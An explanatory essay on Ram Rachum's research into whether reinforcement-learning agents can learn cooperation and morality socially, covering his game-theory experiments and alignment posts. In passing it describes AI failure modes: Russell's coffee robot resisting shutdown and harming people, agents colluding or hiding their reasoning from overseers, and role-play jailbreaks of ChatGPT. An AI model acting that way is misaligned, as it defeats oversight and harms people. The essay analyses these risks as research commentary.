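# Ram Rachum's argument that AI agents' social dynamics matter for alignment

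## The case Rachum makes and how he reached it

AI safety researcher Ram Rachum argues that AI agents, programs that act on their own initiative, could become safer by learning to live with one another. People form their sense of right and wrong by dealing with other people, and Rachum suggests that agents might form one through a similar social process.

Rachum had been a software developer for twelve years when he left Google on 1 March 2022 to do research full time. In the first issue of his newsletter, *First research update!* (2022), he wrote that he expected to live on savings for six to twelve months. Funding took longer. In *Research update* (2023), he reported that ALTER, an Israeli foundation that supports work on AI safety and pandemic preparedness, had agreed in May 2023 to pay for half a year. ALTER's founder, David Manheim, later wrote a series of posts with him for the forum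 LessWrong. Rachum is an affiliate of Reuth Mirsky's laboratory at Tufts University, and in May 2025 he began an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. The difficulty shows up clearly in reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error: an agent acts, receives a number that researchers call the reward, and comes to prefer the actions that earn it more. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, a paper from the explainability project he turned to in 2025, give the standard formulation. At each step *t* the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward *r*ₜ. Training pushes up the expected value of the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

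*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment and affect one another's rewards, but each maximises its own return. Rachum calls such agents selfish in the sense that this return includes no term for anyone else's welfare unless a designer adds one.

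Interpretability and corrigibility also matter to his work. Interpretability is how well people can understand why an AI system does what it does, and corrigibility is how readily the system lets people correct it or shut it down. Both help if alignment fails, because people who can see what a system is doing and stop it have a chance to recover from a mistake in its goals.

### From a simulated society to alignment

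Safety was a small part of the plan at first. Before leaving Google, Rachum gave a talk seven times to a total of about 2,300 people in its offices around the world. In the slides, *Using machine learning to understand our society*, he described a world of RL agents that start out completely selfish and learn to socialise without anyone scripting their behaviour. He wanted to see them cooperate and fight, and form and dissolve groups. He hoped to learn how people cooperate on problems such as global warming, and to find a path towards safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

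Rachum contrasted his approach with an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek in teams. OpenAI's researchers had fixed the teams in advance and rewarded each team collectively, and no agent could change sides. Rachum wanted agents that were imperfect team players, like real people. Selfishness tends to win among such agents, which he illustrated with agents that eat apples. A lone agent that eats greedily kills the trees, goes hungry and learns restraint. When several agents share the same trees, restraint no longer helps, because the others eat whatever one agent leaves and the trees die anyway. His more immediate goal was therefore reciprocity, in which an agent treats others well or badly according to how they have treated it.

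The talk listed safe AGI as a goal without explaining how a simulated society would lead there. Rachum (2022) gave an explanation that August in *Research update*, after attending a summer school on alignment in Prague. He wrote that the field had not settled whether developers should shape the reward to favour moral behaviour or control the agent by limiting its actions or shutting it down once it does something bad. He suspected that neither was the answer, and expected moral values to emerge from a selfish reward if the agent learned alongside the right agents. An agent that learned to reciprocate would be "a form of AI displaying emergent moral values", and alignment researchers, who have very little data about the disasters they want to prevent, could use it as a reference point. He added that he should get the effect in RL experiments before thinking about AGI.

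Reciprocity is a limited kind of morality, though. A selfish agent reciprocates because it benefits from doing so, and it benefits only while the other party can return a favour or retaliate. People may lose the ability to do either with a system much more capable than they are. An agent might keep behaving decently after it stopped benefiting, as many people do, but the hunch gives no reason to expect this.

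By October Rachum was preparing a poster on his research for an AI safety conference in Israel. On his research site, he now puts safety first and treats social behaviour as the means to it. He says there that he plans to study how animals and people live together and apply what he learns to the design of agents.

### Teams that people can read and correct

In the spring of 2024 Rachum joined a community of researchers run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In his member profile, *Ram Rachum*, he writes more specifically that a team of people works more transparently than one person does, and that a group of agents working together on a task could provide interpretability and corrigibility in the same way.

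Rachum does not explain the mechanism, but it is familiar from offices. Someone who works alone can keep the whole plan in their head, but members of a team have to divide the work, ask for things and explain delays, so an outsider can follow much of the work by reading their messages. Colleagues can object to a bad idea, and a manager can replace one member without stopping the project.

How much of this carries over to AI agents depends on conditions that human teams usually meet without special effort. The agents would have to communicate in a form that people can follow. RL agents that develop signals in pursuit of reward have no particular reason to make them readable, and agents that write to each other in English may still leave out the actual reasons for a decision. The agents would also have to refrain from colluding. Human teams stay honest partly because their members have separate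 loyalties and any of them might talk to the boss. Copies of a single model, or agents that share one reward, may have no such divisions. Collusion is one of three broad kinds of failure, along with miscoordination and conflict, in the 2025 report on multi-agent risks announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*. This risk is awkward for Rachum because the reciprocity he hopes to elicit can sustain collusion as well as cooperation.

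Correction is complicated because some refusals are useful, a point Rachum met early on through Mirsky. Rachum (2022) retold Mirsky's example of a guide dog in a *Research update* that December. The dog follows its owner's lead all day but blocks the way if the owner tries to cross a busy street before the light is green. An assistant that always gave in would be worse at its job. A team whose members sometimes refuse an order might be safer for the same reason, provided that people can tell a refusal like the dog's from one that merely protects the agents' own plans.

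Rachum planned to pursue the idea with opponent shaping, a family of training methods in which an agent takes account of how its actions change what other agents learn. He applied to the Cooperative AI Foundation for a grant but did not get it. The reviewers, whom Rachum (2024) quoted in *Research update*, saw the proposal as using multi-agent methods on an important problem about aligning a single system, which fell outside the foundation's focus. Rachum thought this was fair. Their objection concerned fit, so it is little evidence about whether a team of agents would be easier to read and correct, which experiments still need to test.

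### The 2024 essay

Rachum published the broader argument in August 2024 in *Can AI agents learn to be good?* (Rachum, 2024), a guest post for the Future of Life Institute that he described on LessWrong as his first public writing on AI safety. The post starts from the difference between an assistant and an agent. Somebody who asks ChatGPT how long cooked cauliflower lasts in the fridge is using an assistant. An agent senses its environment, makes decisions, starts interactions with people and changes its behaviour as it learns. Agency comes in degrees. A self-driving car takes its destination from a passenger, as a lift does, but it makes thousands of small decisions on the way. Personal agents were ordinary consumer products by late 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's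 Muse in a month and a half, and Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) described OpenAI's release of its Dots agents to more users.

Rachum next argues that trial and error can teach an agent to do harm that nobody intended. He imagines a robot that learns to fetch coffee, with a reward that depends on the coffee's quality, its price and the speed of delivery. The robot tries small variations and keeps whatever raises the reward. Paying with a stolen credit card number cuts the cost. Jumping the queue saves two minutes, and killing the other customers saves more. The robot comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), but Russell uses it to make a different point. He argues that even a harmless errand gives the robot a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

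Rachum's version requires a reward that leaves out the harm and a robot that keeps experimenting where it can hurt someone. Engineers can work on both, for instance by penalising harm or training in simulation, although the robot will still carry over whatever habits were rewarded in the simulator. Actual incidents are less sensational and harder to diagnose. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues mention robotaxis that learned to brake needlessly hard near cyclists, and warehouse robots that sped towards each other and swerved at the last moment, three of which collided and started a massive fire. They leave the cause open. The incentives may have been wrong, or the machines may have lacked information or met conditions unlike those in their training.

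Rachum doubts that rules against cheating, stealing and violence can solve the problem, partly because users of ChatGPT quickly got around its rules after its launch in 2022. They hid forbidden requests inside role-play, for example, and found new tricks as OpenAI blocked the old ones. He also thinks that any set of moral rules fails in some cases, and cites the trolley problem, in which a person must either divert a trolley so that it kills one person or let it kill five.

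Rachum then turns to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms which a computer could list, and which is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. He suggests that there might be a moral analogue, so that every system of rules contains at least one dilemma that nobody can resolve without breaking a rule or inventing a new one. Informal counterexamples are easy to find. "Save the greater number, and toss a coin if the numbers are equal" settles every trolley problem without contradicting itself. But people can't accept all the answers such a rule gives, since it would also require a surgeon to kill one patient to supply organs for five. The essay relies only on the weaker claim that nobody has written a list of rules whose answers are acceptable in every case.

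The jailbreaks are evidence that ChatGPT failed to recognise a disguised request, not that its rule against giving out recipes for illegal drugs was unclear. An agent that had learned goodness from its peers could fall for the same disguise, just as people with sound morals often fall for confidence tricks.

Rachum's central inference starts from the claim that people get a vague picture of what a good person is from their experience of one another, and condense it into rules because rules are easier to share and agree on. If that is right, an AI that learns the rules gets the condensed version and misses the experience behind it. Rachum proposes recreating the social process with agents, because it "might" give them a robust understanding of being good. He argues briefly for his account of how people come by their morals, but the step from people to machines is a conjecture, and he presents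 it as one.

How social life affects people depends heavily on the dispositions they are born with, which evolution shaped over a very long time. An RL agent begins with a reward function instead. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, a post that calls for similar research on "social AI", asks whether human morality is a quirk of primate evolution or whether some moral values are universal. If it is a quirk, a society of agents could run indefinitely and still arrive at something people would not recognise as good. Rachum's essay does not address this question, and only his later work with Manheim considers whether social experience is enough to produce empathy. Even universal principles of cooperation would leave open who benefits from them, since agents that grow up among other agents may learn to be good only to each other.

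The research Rachum cites does not show that agents' social dynamics matter for alignment. He draws on a 2023 position paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* for the speculation that social relationships will let agents solve problems that a single agent could not, which is a claim about ability. He also points to OpenAI's hide-and-seek, to Concordia, a Google DeepMind experiment in which language models talk to each other, and to his own team's work on how agents form rankings, *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). These are reasons to believe that groups of agents develop social patterns, but those patterns may be no more than a pecking order like that of chickens.

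One can think that relations between agents matter and still reject the inference from human moral learning. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2026) calls for a research programme because agents now act in an ecosystem with many others, where misaligned incentives or incompatible designs can produce poor outcomes for society. The paper describes its case as independent of any comparison between artificial and human behaviour. Rachum's proposal is more ambitious and depends on that comparison being valid.

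Rachum acknowledges, "This line of research is not being applied to AI Safety yet." For that to happen, agents would first have to show social behaviour much closer to the human level, including an understanding of right and wrong. Researchers would then have to train them on real-world tasks and get them to apply that understanding in a way that fits human values, norms and cultural practices.

Language models can talk fluently about right and wrong, but their behaviour is less consistent. The EuroSafeAI Lab describes a 2026 study that tested nine frontier models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The study added a moral context in which the ethical choice cost money. No model behaved morally throughout, and their choices varied with the structure of the game, the moral framing, the risk to their own survival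 and the opponent's behaviour. This suggests that better language models will not automatically have the understanding Rachum asks for. The study does not count against his idea, because it did not test agents that had learned their morals socially.

Fitting an agent's moral understanding to human values may prove the harder task, and it brings back the problem Rachum hoped to escape. Somebody has to judge whether what the agents have learned is acceptable, case by case if there are no rules, and be able to change it if it isn't.

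## His experiments on reciprocity, hierarchies and teams

Rachum's experiments deal with something more basic than an understanding of right and wrong. For the most part he has tried to get selfish agents to treat each other well when it benefits them, and the standard test of that is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In his 2022 talk, Rachum used these payoffs:

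| Your reward | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | +1 | −2 |
| You defect | +2 | −1 |

Defecting gets you 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. You get 2 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and −1 instead of −2 if they defect. When both players reason this way, they each get −1, but they would each have got +1 if they had both cooperated.

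If the game repeats, a player can respond to the other's last move. Tit-for-tat, which Rachum calls the "hello world" of reciprocity, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If you defect once against a tit-for-tat player and then go back to cooperating, you gain 1 now but lose 3 in the next round, when your opponent defects and you get −2 instead of +1. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, steady cooperation is at least as good as defecting once when 3γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/3. A player who defects permanently gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. Those later losses add up to 2γ/(1 − γ), which also reaches 1 at γ = 1/3.

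RL researchers usually set γ far above that, so a learning agent has ample reason to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. Rachum wanted agents to discover tit-for-tat for themselves, but "they just don't get it".

### Why simple learners defect

The trouble is that cooperation pays only if the opponent already reciprocates. Say your opponent responds only to your last move, and cooperates with probability *p* if you cooperated and *q* if you defected. Cooperating costs you 1 now and raises the chance of a cooperative reply by *p* − *q*. Such a reply is worth 3 to you whichever move you make next, so cooperation pays only if

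3γ(*p* − *q*) > 1

With tit-for-tat, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. An untrained agent acts roughly at random, so *p* and *q* are about equal and the left side is about zero. Its opponent therefore earns 1 more per round by defecting, and learns to do so. The agent learns to defect for the same reason. Once both mostly defect, either one loses a point if it tries cooperating. Rachum calls this a catch-22, in which a would-be good person is "crushed by the crowd". He adds that random acts of kindness do happen, and that the challenge is to build a lasting relationship from them.

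Opponent shaping gets around this by including the opponent's learning in the calculation. An ordinary agent adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to increase its expected return *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. In LOLA, a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent increases

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which it takes to improve its own return *V*₂, and η is the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁ because what the opponent learns depends on how the agent treats it. An agent that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection teaches its opponent to cooperate. LOLA takes this effect into account when updating the agent, so the agent can have an incentive to reciprocate before any other agent does.

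In his slides, Rachum claimed, with an asterisk, that no researcher had got selfish agents to cooperate. Opponent shaping had already done so in small games, but with strong assumptions. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that methods like LOLA require the agent to assume a particular learning rule for its opponent, and that this assumption becomes inconsistent if the opponent is shaping too. In other methods, one agent learns slowly while it watches a naive opponent go through many updates, so somebody has to assign the two roles in advance.

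### A pecking order among learning agents

Rachum's 2024 paper with four co-authors, *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is about a different game. A dominance hierarchy is a stable ranking in which lower-ranked members give way to higher-ranked ones, and the team built one out of the game of Chicken. Each player chooses hawk, which means insisting on the prize, or dove, which means yielding:

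| Your reward | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| You play dove | 0 | −2 |
| You play hawk | +5 | −10 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, your best move depends on your opponent. If it plays hawk with probability *h*, your average payoff is 5 − 15*h* for hawk and −2*h* for dove, so dove is better once *h* exceeds 5/13, or about 38%. An agent that happens to be more aggressive early on can push its opponent into playing dove, which makes its aggression even more rewarding.

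In the group version, Chicken Coop, six agents form random pairs in each episode and play one round. Each agent sees only its opponent's number. The researchers trained 300 separate populations, giving every agent its own neural network and a standard RL algorithm. They did not reward rank itself.

They defined an agent's aggressiveness *g* towards an opponent as the share of encounters with that opponent in which the agent played hawk. Agent *i* dominates agent *j* if *gᵢ* − *gⱼ* exceeds 0.55. The hierarchy is the set of these relationships, one for each of the 15 pairs, which allows 2¹⁵ or 32,768 possible arrangements.

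The populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared only three times each. Just 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The others were straight rankings from top to bottom, although only 720 of the possible arrangements are rankings of this kind. The agents almost always formed a ranking, but which agent ranked highest was arbitrary.

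The ranking depended on agents recognising each other. The more often the researchers replaced an opponent's number with a random one, the smaller the gaps in aggressiveness became.

The team also tested whether a hierarchy could persist as its members were replaced. They put some agents from a trained population among untrained newcomers, trained the newcomers, and checked how many of the relationships between newcomers matched those in the original group. Chance would match half. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%. The researchers point out that each experienced agent knows part of the hierarchy and enforces it, because it keeps playing hawk against agents with the numbers it used to dominate, and a newcomer that fights back takes the −10 penalty. This doesn't directly explain how newcomers treat each other, but a newcomer that keeps losing to experienced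 agents probably also becomes more submissive towards its peers.

The comparison with animals is looser. The researchers compared their agents with 14 groups of four hens and found that individuals in both tended to keep their positions, high or low. They also compared populations of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to involve a cycle. But the researchers had chosen the agents' learning rate to maximize the similarity, so the match with mice is weak evidence that the same process produces both hierarchies.

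The experiment bears on safety because it shows that selfish agents can stop fighting without anyone designing the peace, but it doesn't show that the peace is a good one. In a linear hierarchy, the top agent earns 5 from every encounter and the bottom agent earns −2. If the agents couldn't tell each other apart and all played hawk 5/13 of the time, each would average about −0.8. Five of the six therefore gain from the hierarchy, while the lowest-ranked agent does worse. Two agents that took turns playing hawk would average 1.5 each, but these agents couldn't take turns because they saw only a number.

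Newcomers also received the same treatment as whoever had their number before them, regardless of their own conduct. A society of AI agents could be similarly orderly and still leave people near the bottom of its hierarchy.

The paper suggests that operators might recognise their own way of making decisions in a group of agents, which is a further reason for Rachum's idea that such groups might be easier to interpret and correct. Chicken Coop can't test this hypothesis because the game has no operators and no work to supervise.

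The experiments' other limits are mostly about realism. They used one algorithm, and preliminary runs with faster learning produced unstable ranks. High rank carried no risk, though dominant animals often take risks to keep their position. Each agent belonged to a single hierarchy and shared no goal with the others. The researchers also proposed adding opponent shaping, which might lead an agent to try to make others defer to it.

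### From pairs to teams

Rachum tried opponent shaping next and reported the results informally in his newsletter. In October 2024, after months of working with POLA, an existing descendant of LOLA, he announced his own algorithm, Viola. He kept its details for a future paper, but said that it made agents more reciprocal with less training.

Rachum showed one run in which three agents each played the repeated prisoner's dilemma separately against the other two. The rewards would level off for a while and then all change together, which reminded him of cats that stare at each other for minutes before a sudden fight. Agents 0 and 1 responded to each other's behaviour for most of the run. But between epochs 30 and 65, agent 0 kept cooperating while agent 1 defected, and he didn't know why.

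His next goal was to get agents to form teams, which he defined as separate groups whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. In January 2025 Rachum described a warm-up experiment with six agents, numbered 0 to 5. A program matched them at random for 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and didn't tell them whom they were playing. With opponent shaping, most or all of them would normally learn to cooperate, so Rachum added a rule. If an odd-numbered and an even-numbered agent cooperated, both lost the reward for cooperating and received a signal that this had happened. The agents split into an odd team and an even team.

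The rules force this outcome, so it is little evidence of whether agents would form teams by themselves. Rachum acknowledged this, and used the game mainly to check that his metrics and diagrams could detect a team. He also showed a less artificial game, in which agents 3, 4, 6 and 7 formed one team and agents 2 and 5 formed another, and some agents changed sides over time. He didn't disclose its rules, so it is impossible to judge how much they caused the teams to form.

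Rachum's definition of a team also matters for safety, because it includes hostility to outsiders. To benefit from agents' teamwork, people have to be on the team, or the agents need some reason to treat non-members well.

### The move to explainability

The puzzle about agent 0 had already led Rachum to start developing a method for explaining what agents learn. The first version was meant to find the situations in which a change in an agent's behaviour had most increased its reward. He tested it on a textbook corridor problem with three easy positions and one confusing one, and it identified the confusing position even when he increased the number of easy positions to ten.

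Rachum spent the first month of his 2025 internship at CHAI studying oscillations in his agents' cooperation rates, and gave a talk there about them. He mentioned the work in his June newsletter but gave no result. By October he was moving from agents' social behaviour to explainability. His technique now took any user-defined measure of behaviour and looked for the moments in training that had most encouraged that behaviour. He later renamed it Experience Breakdown, and in January 2026 he was preparing a paper on it for the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC).

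In February Rachum said he developed the method because his agents "weren't behaving reciprocally" and he wanted to know why, for example whether the environment gave them no incentive to be nice. This seems to conflict with the "highly reciprocal" behaviour he reported in 2024. The agents may have been in different setups, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the results of the Viola run as provisional.

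While reading up on the field, Rachum found that existing methods could explain a single action or an agent's whole policy, but not a pattern of behaviour. If you ask someone why they punched a stranger, "there wasn't room to kick" explains the action and misses the question. Rachum and colleagues therefore define a behaviour measure as any function *m* that turns a policy π, an agent's rule for choosing actions, into a number. For reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma they propose the average probability that the agent copies its opponent's last move:

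*m*(π) = 𝔼ₒ∼𝒟 [π(opponent's last move | *o*)]

The average is over a fixed set 𝒟 of observations *o*. If half of them follow cooperation by the opponent and half follow defection, *m* equals ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2, where *p* and *q* are now the agent's own chances of cooperating in those two cases. An agent that ignores its opponent scores 0.5 and tit-for-tat scores 1. The score depends heavily on which observations are used. If they all came from a pair stuck in mutual defection, an agent that always defects would also score 1. The paper acknowledges that choosing observations can be very difficult.

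The paper came out as a preprint in March 2026, without Experience Breakdown. It describes how three existing methods could be adapted to explain behaviour, but implements none of them. One would score each training experience by how far it pushed the agent towards the behaviour, but would count only the effect on the current round of learning. That would be a serious gap in explaining reciprocity, because its benefits arrive later, after the other agent has changed.

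The paper's worked example is a simulated car that first learns to avoid collisions and later drives faster and crashes more, because the reward for speed outweighs the extra penalties. Rachum had tried to use Experience Breakdown to explain agents' behaviour in a driving simulation, but almost every attempt had produced output that explained nothing. He suspected, among other things, that standard training techniques such as momentum shift an agent's parameters in a different direction from the gradient the method analyses. In April he wrote that the method had worked in his multi-agent experiments the previous summer, where the agents had less to observe, and regretted that the paper was "only a problem formulation without a solution". He had submitted it to RLC, but the conference's pre-proceedings in RLJ (2026) do not include it.

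### Cooperation through mutual pressure

Meanwhile, Weis and colleagues at Google got selfish agents to cooperate using ordinary RL, without a built-in model of how opponents learn. They trained the agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. Half the time an agent played another learner. Otherwise it played a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round, and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from an opponent's moves which kind it was. They learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard algorithm and one the team designed.

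Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the researchers removed the varied opponents, or when they told agents whom they were playing. In Chicken Coop, by contrast, agents had to recognise each other to form a stable order. Telling agents whom they are playing removes the need to infer the opponent's strategy. An agent that has to infer it learns to adjust its play during the episode, which lets the opponent influence how it plays.

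The researchers tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent against the simple programs until it could find a good response to each one within an episode. They then froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt. It drew the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms and kept the larger share of the reward. Finally, the researchers trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

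This is good evidence for part of Rachum's hunch. Selfish agents can learn to cooperate from one another, and it matters how varied their partners are. But they learned to cooperate by putting pressure on each other. The frozen agent could adapt within a game but couldn't learn to push back, so the pressure went only one way.

Weis and colleagues expect their approach to extend to foundation models, the large models behind current chatbots and agents, because those already adapt to what they read during a conversation. Their experiments used small networks that chose between two moves. A more direct test of Rachum's idea would be to train language-model agents among varied partners and then observe how they treat someone who cannot retaliate.

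## Conflict as something alignment should keep

Even if selfish agents learn to keep the peace, people may not want to live in the society that results. In a 2025 series on LessWrong, Rachum and Manheim argue that a good future contains a lot of disagreement, and that AI should help people live with it instead of making it disappear.

They published the first post, *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment*, on 21 August 2025 and the second, *Messy on Purpose*, on 7 October. Neither got much attention. By mid-October, Manheim's LessWrong profile showed 25 points and 34 comments for Part 1, and 14 points and three comments for Part 2. A post Manheim wrote alone and published two days before Part 2 had 66 points. Downvotes lower the total, and a reader noticed that Part 1 had received many. Manheim gave even odds that more than half of them came within a minute of the voter opening the post.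 He handled the replies to critics himself. Rachum's profile that month listed no comments by him on either post.

### Keeping rules and keeping arguments

Rachum and Manheim define "conservative" and "liberal" by people's attitude to existing social rules, whatever the rules are about. A conservative treats a rule as legitimate until someone shows it does harm, while a liberal treats it as suspect until someone justifies it. For example, a liberal sees a dress code for formal occasions as pointless, while a conservative sees it as a shared symbol worth preserving. Some readers objected that real politics doesn't divide this way, and Manheim agreed that the post described one conservative vision among many. The argument doesn't need the labels, since it depends only on who has to prove their case.

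The post also draws on agonistic democracy, a school of political thought which holds that democracy works through contained conflict rather than consensus. Rachum and Manheim cite Carl Schmitt, who held that politics begins with the distinction between friend and enemy, and Chantal Mouffe, who argues that institutions should contain conflict without erasing it. They infer that disagreement can be valuable in itself, whereas many plans for AI treat it as a problem. The usual hope is that AI will make the world so much richer that nobody has to give way. Rachum and Manheim reply that this assumes the disagreement had no value.

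Keeping conflict is a different aim from keeping rules, though. Agonistic democracy values the conflict between people who campaign against an old rule and people who defend it, so it gives as much reason to protect the campaign as the rule. It supports institutions in which the losing side can try again, and gives no special standing to the norms in force when AGI arrives.

Rachum and Manheim worry that an AI system built to remove pain would eventually remove limits too. It would start with the pain that people impose on each other, and few would object. But limits also hurt, even when they are set out of care, as when parents disappoint a teenager by making them come home early. Rachum and Manheim imagine a teenager who is never told no and gets virtual challenges that feel deeply meaningful. They call this "cultural anesthesia".

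Rachum and Manheim see the same danger in two visions of the future. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world that has solved politics, suffering and scarcity. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Rachum and Manheim argue that both require human values to converge. They prefer a future in which values keep conflicting and AI helps communities maintain their norms and settle disputes without flattening the differences.

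Rachum and Manheim also compare AGI to a child. Parents try to pass on their religion, their manners and even their favourite team, and often fail. Children push at one rule at a time. They can keep asking after a hundred refusals, but a single yes sets a precedent, and once phones are normal for ten-year-olds, a parent who refuses looks strange. Rachum and Manheim conclude that raising a child is not an optimisation problem. Good parents let their ideals change gradually as the child takes them over, and people may have to accept something similar from AGI.

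This comparison leaves out much of what makes parenthood bearable. Children share their parents' biology, take years to grow up and join a society that restrains them if their upbringing fails. An AGI might have none of these safeguards.

Part 1 concludes that alignment should treat status and power as parts of human life worth keeping, rather than as defects to fix. In a world where everything adapts to each person, status becomes cosmetic and nobody needs to compromise. The post argues reasonably that people would miss something in such a world. It gives much less attention to people who have little status or power now, and who would bear most of the burden of preserving them.

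### Responsibilities and gradual failure

Part 2 rejects alignment as a goal if it means reducing everything people care about to a single objective. Rachum and Manheim appeal to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Under majority voting, for example, if one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

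Rachum and Manheim infer that society must choose between living with conflict and erasing the losers. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it covers only methods based on rankings and has no bearing on what happens to the losers afterwards. A society can use an imperfect method, compensate those who lose and vote again next year.

Rachum and Manheim want AI systems to have responsibilities instead of goals. They compare this to the difference between a right to happiness and a right to pursue it. A government that guarantees happiness has to keep changing society until everyone is happy, while one that protects the pursuit of happiness only has to avoid interfering unduly. An AI system with responsibilities would likewise have to keep the effects of its actions broadly acceptable and follow existing norms. When norms conflict, it would avoid the hard case, as considerate members of an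 online forum stay away from inflammatory topics.

This partly answers a problem in Rachum's 2024 essay, which is that nobody has written rules that give acceptable answers in every case. A system that can decline doesn't need an answer for every case. But a self-driving car whose brakes have failed can't decline to hit something. Someone also has to decide what counts as broadly acceptable, and people with different values will disagree about that.

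Rachum and Manheim also want AI to optimise less. They write that developers should aim for quantilizers at most. A quantilizer starts from the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take. An optimiser would pick the best of these, but a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q*, which limits the damage if the measure of "best" is wrong. If the trusted source would cause an expected harm *c*, the quantilizer causes at most *c*/*q*, and it reaches that limit only when all the harmful actions fall in the top fraction. With *q* = 0.1, the limit is 10*c*.

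Many alignment researchers work on scalable oversight, ways for people, usually with help from AI, to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Rachum and Manheim doubt that any one component, including a supervisor, can keep gaining power safely. They prefer arrangements that fail gradually, with several centres of authority, limits on speed, veto points, permissions that expire and ways to undo mistakes.

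Such arrangements work best if the parts fail independently. For example, if five independent checks each missed one failure in five, all five would miss the same failure only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Five copies of one model with the same blind spot would still miss one in five. Rachum's teams of agents need this independence too.

Part 2 names Rachum's work on dominance hierarchies as one possible foundation, but calls it "several steps removed from solutions". That description is fair because the experiment, though relevant to how AI systems might come to restrain one another, involved no people and no norms beyond the agents' own habits of giving way.

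### Whether CEV needs agreement

One commenter on Part 1 thought that Rachum and Manheim had missed the point of CEV. Yudkowsky predicts that many disagreements would fade if people knew more and thought longer, but CEV is supposed to work reasonably well even if he is wrong. The AI helps with whatever parts of people's extrapolated wishes agree, and if none do, the process returns an error and the AI does nothing. The commenter described CEV as an efficient way to resolve conflict, and added that people could still resolve their own conflicts if doing so mattered to them.

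Manheim accepted that CEV could work like this in principle, but said that people who rely on it generally expect disagreements to dissolve. He added that if agonistic democracy is right, any solution meant to resolve conflict efficiently destroys human values. The commenter pointed out that this would count against democracy, markets and mediation. Manheim then said that he objected to solutions that bypass the people involved, and that he didn't think conflict was good as such.

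This reply makes the claim much narrower and better. Two neighbours who work out a dispute over a fence may gain something they would lose if a machine predicted the settlement and imposed it. But CEV can accommodate this, because people who knew more and thought longer might still want to settle their own disputes. The commenter cited an essay in which Yudkowsky suggests that the best help might be a world with stable, understandable rules that people can use to shape their own futures. The remaining disagreement is about how much an AI should do on people's behalf.

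Manheim also doubts that CEV would find anything coherent to act on. He argues that an arbitrary complex system has almost no chance of pursuing a coherent outcome, and that this "at least slightly" suggests the same about most agents. But people aren't arbitrary systems, and they already agree on much, such as wanting their children to survive. The doubt is more serious for contested questions, where a small difference in the extrapolation's starting point might lead to a very different answer.

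### Competition after AGI

The commenter sunwillrise agreed that CEV and *Deep Utopia* assume convergence, but argued that Rachum and Manheim had given no reason to think existing norms could survive AGI. People can lose a norm they still believe in, because those who refuse to adapt lose resources to those who do. For example, if two communities start equally rich, and one keeps its norms and grows by 2% a year while the other drops them and grows by 10%, the second will be more than forty times as rich after fifty years. According to sunwillrise, people could avoid this if AGI didn't arrive soon, if regulators slowed its development enough for society to adjust at each step, or if a single power took over the world and enforced the old norms, though this last option would have little appeal for conservatives.

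Manheim agreed that the current trajectory wouldn't preserve any values, conservative or otherwise. He said this was why he and Rachum wanted to discuss futures besides techno-utopia and extinction, and that Part 1 had never claimed its vision was achievable. When sunwillrise repeated that the objection was about viability, Manheim asked where the post had argued that the vision was viable. His reply doesn't answer the objection, because it treats the post as a discussion of what to want rather than a proposal, although Part 1 had called achievability the critical question.

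Part 2 describes a similar danger. Rachum and Manheim write that global competition between cultures tends to leave one winner, which need not be the culture in which people flourish. The brakes they propose would slow this down, but if only one country used them, it would fall behind. The brakes would have to apply to every serious competitor, which requires international agreement that competition makes difficult.

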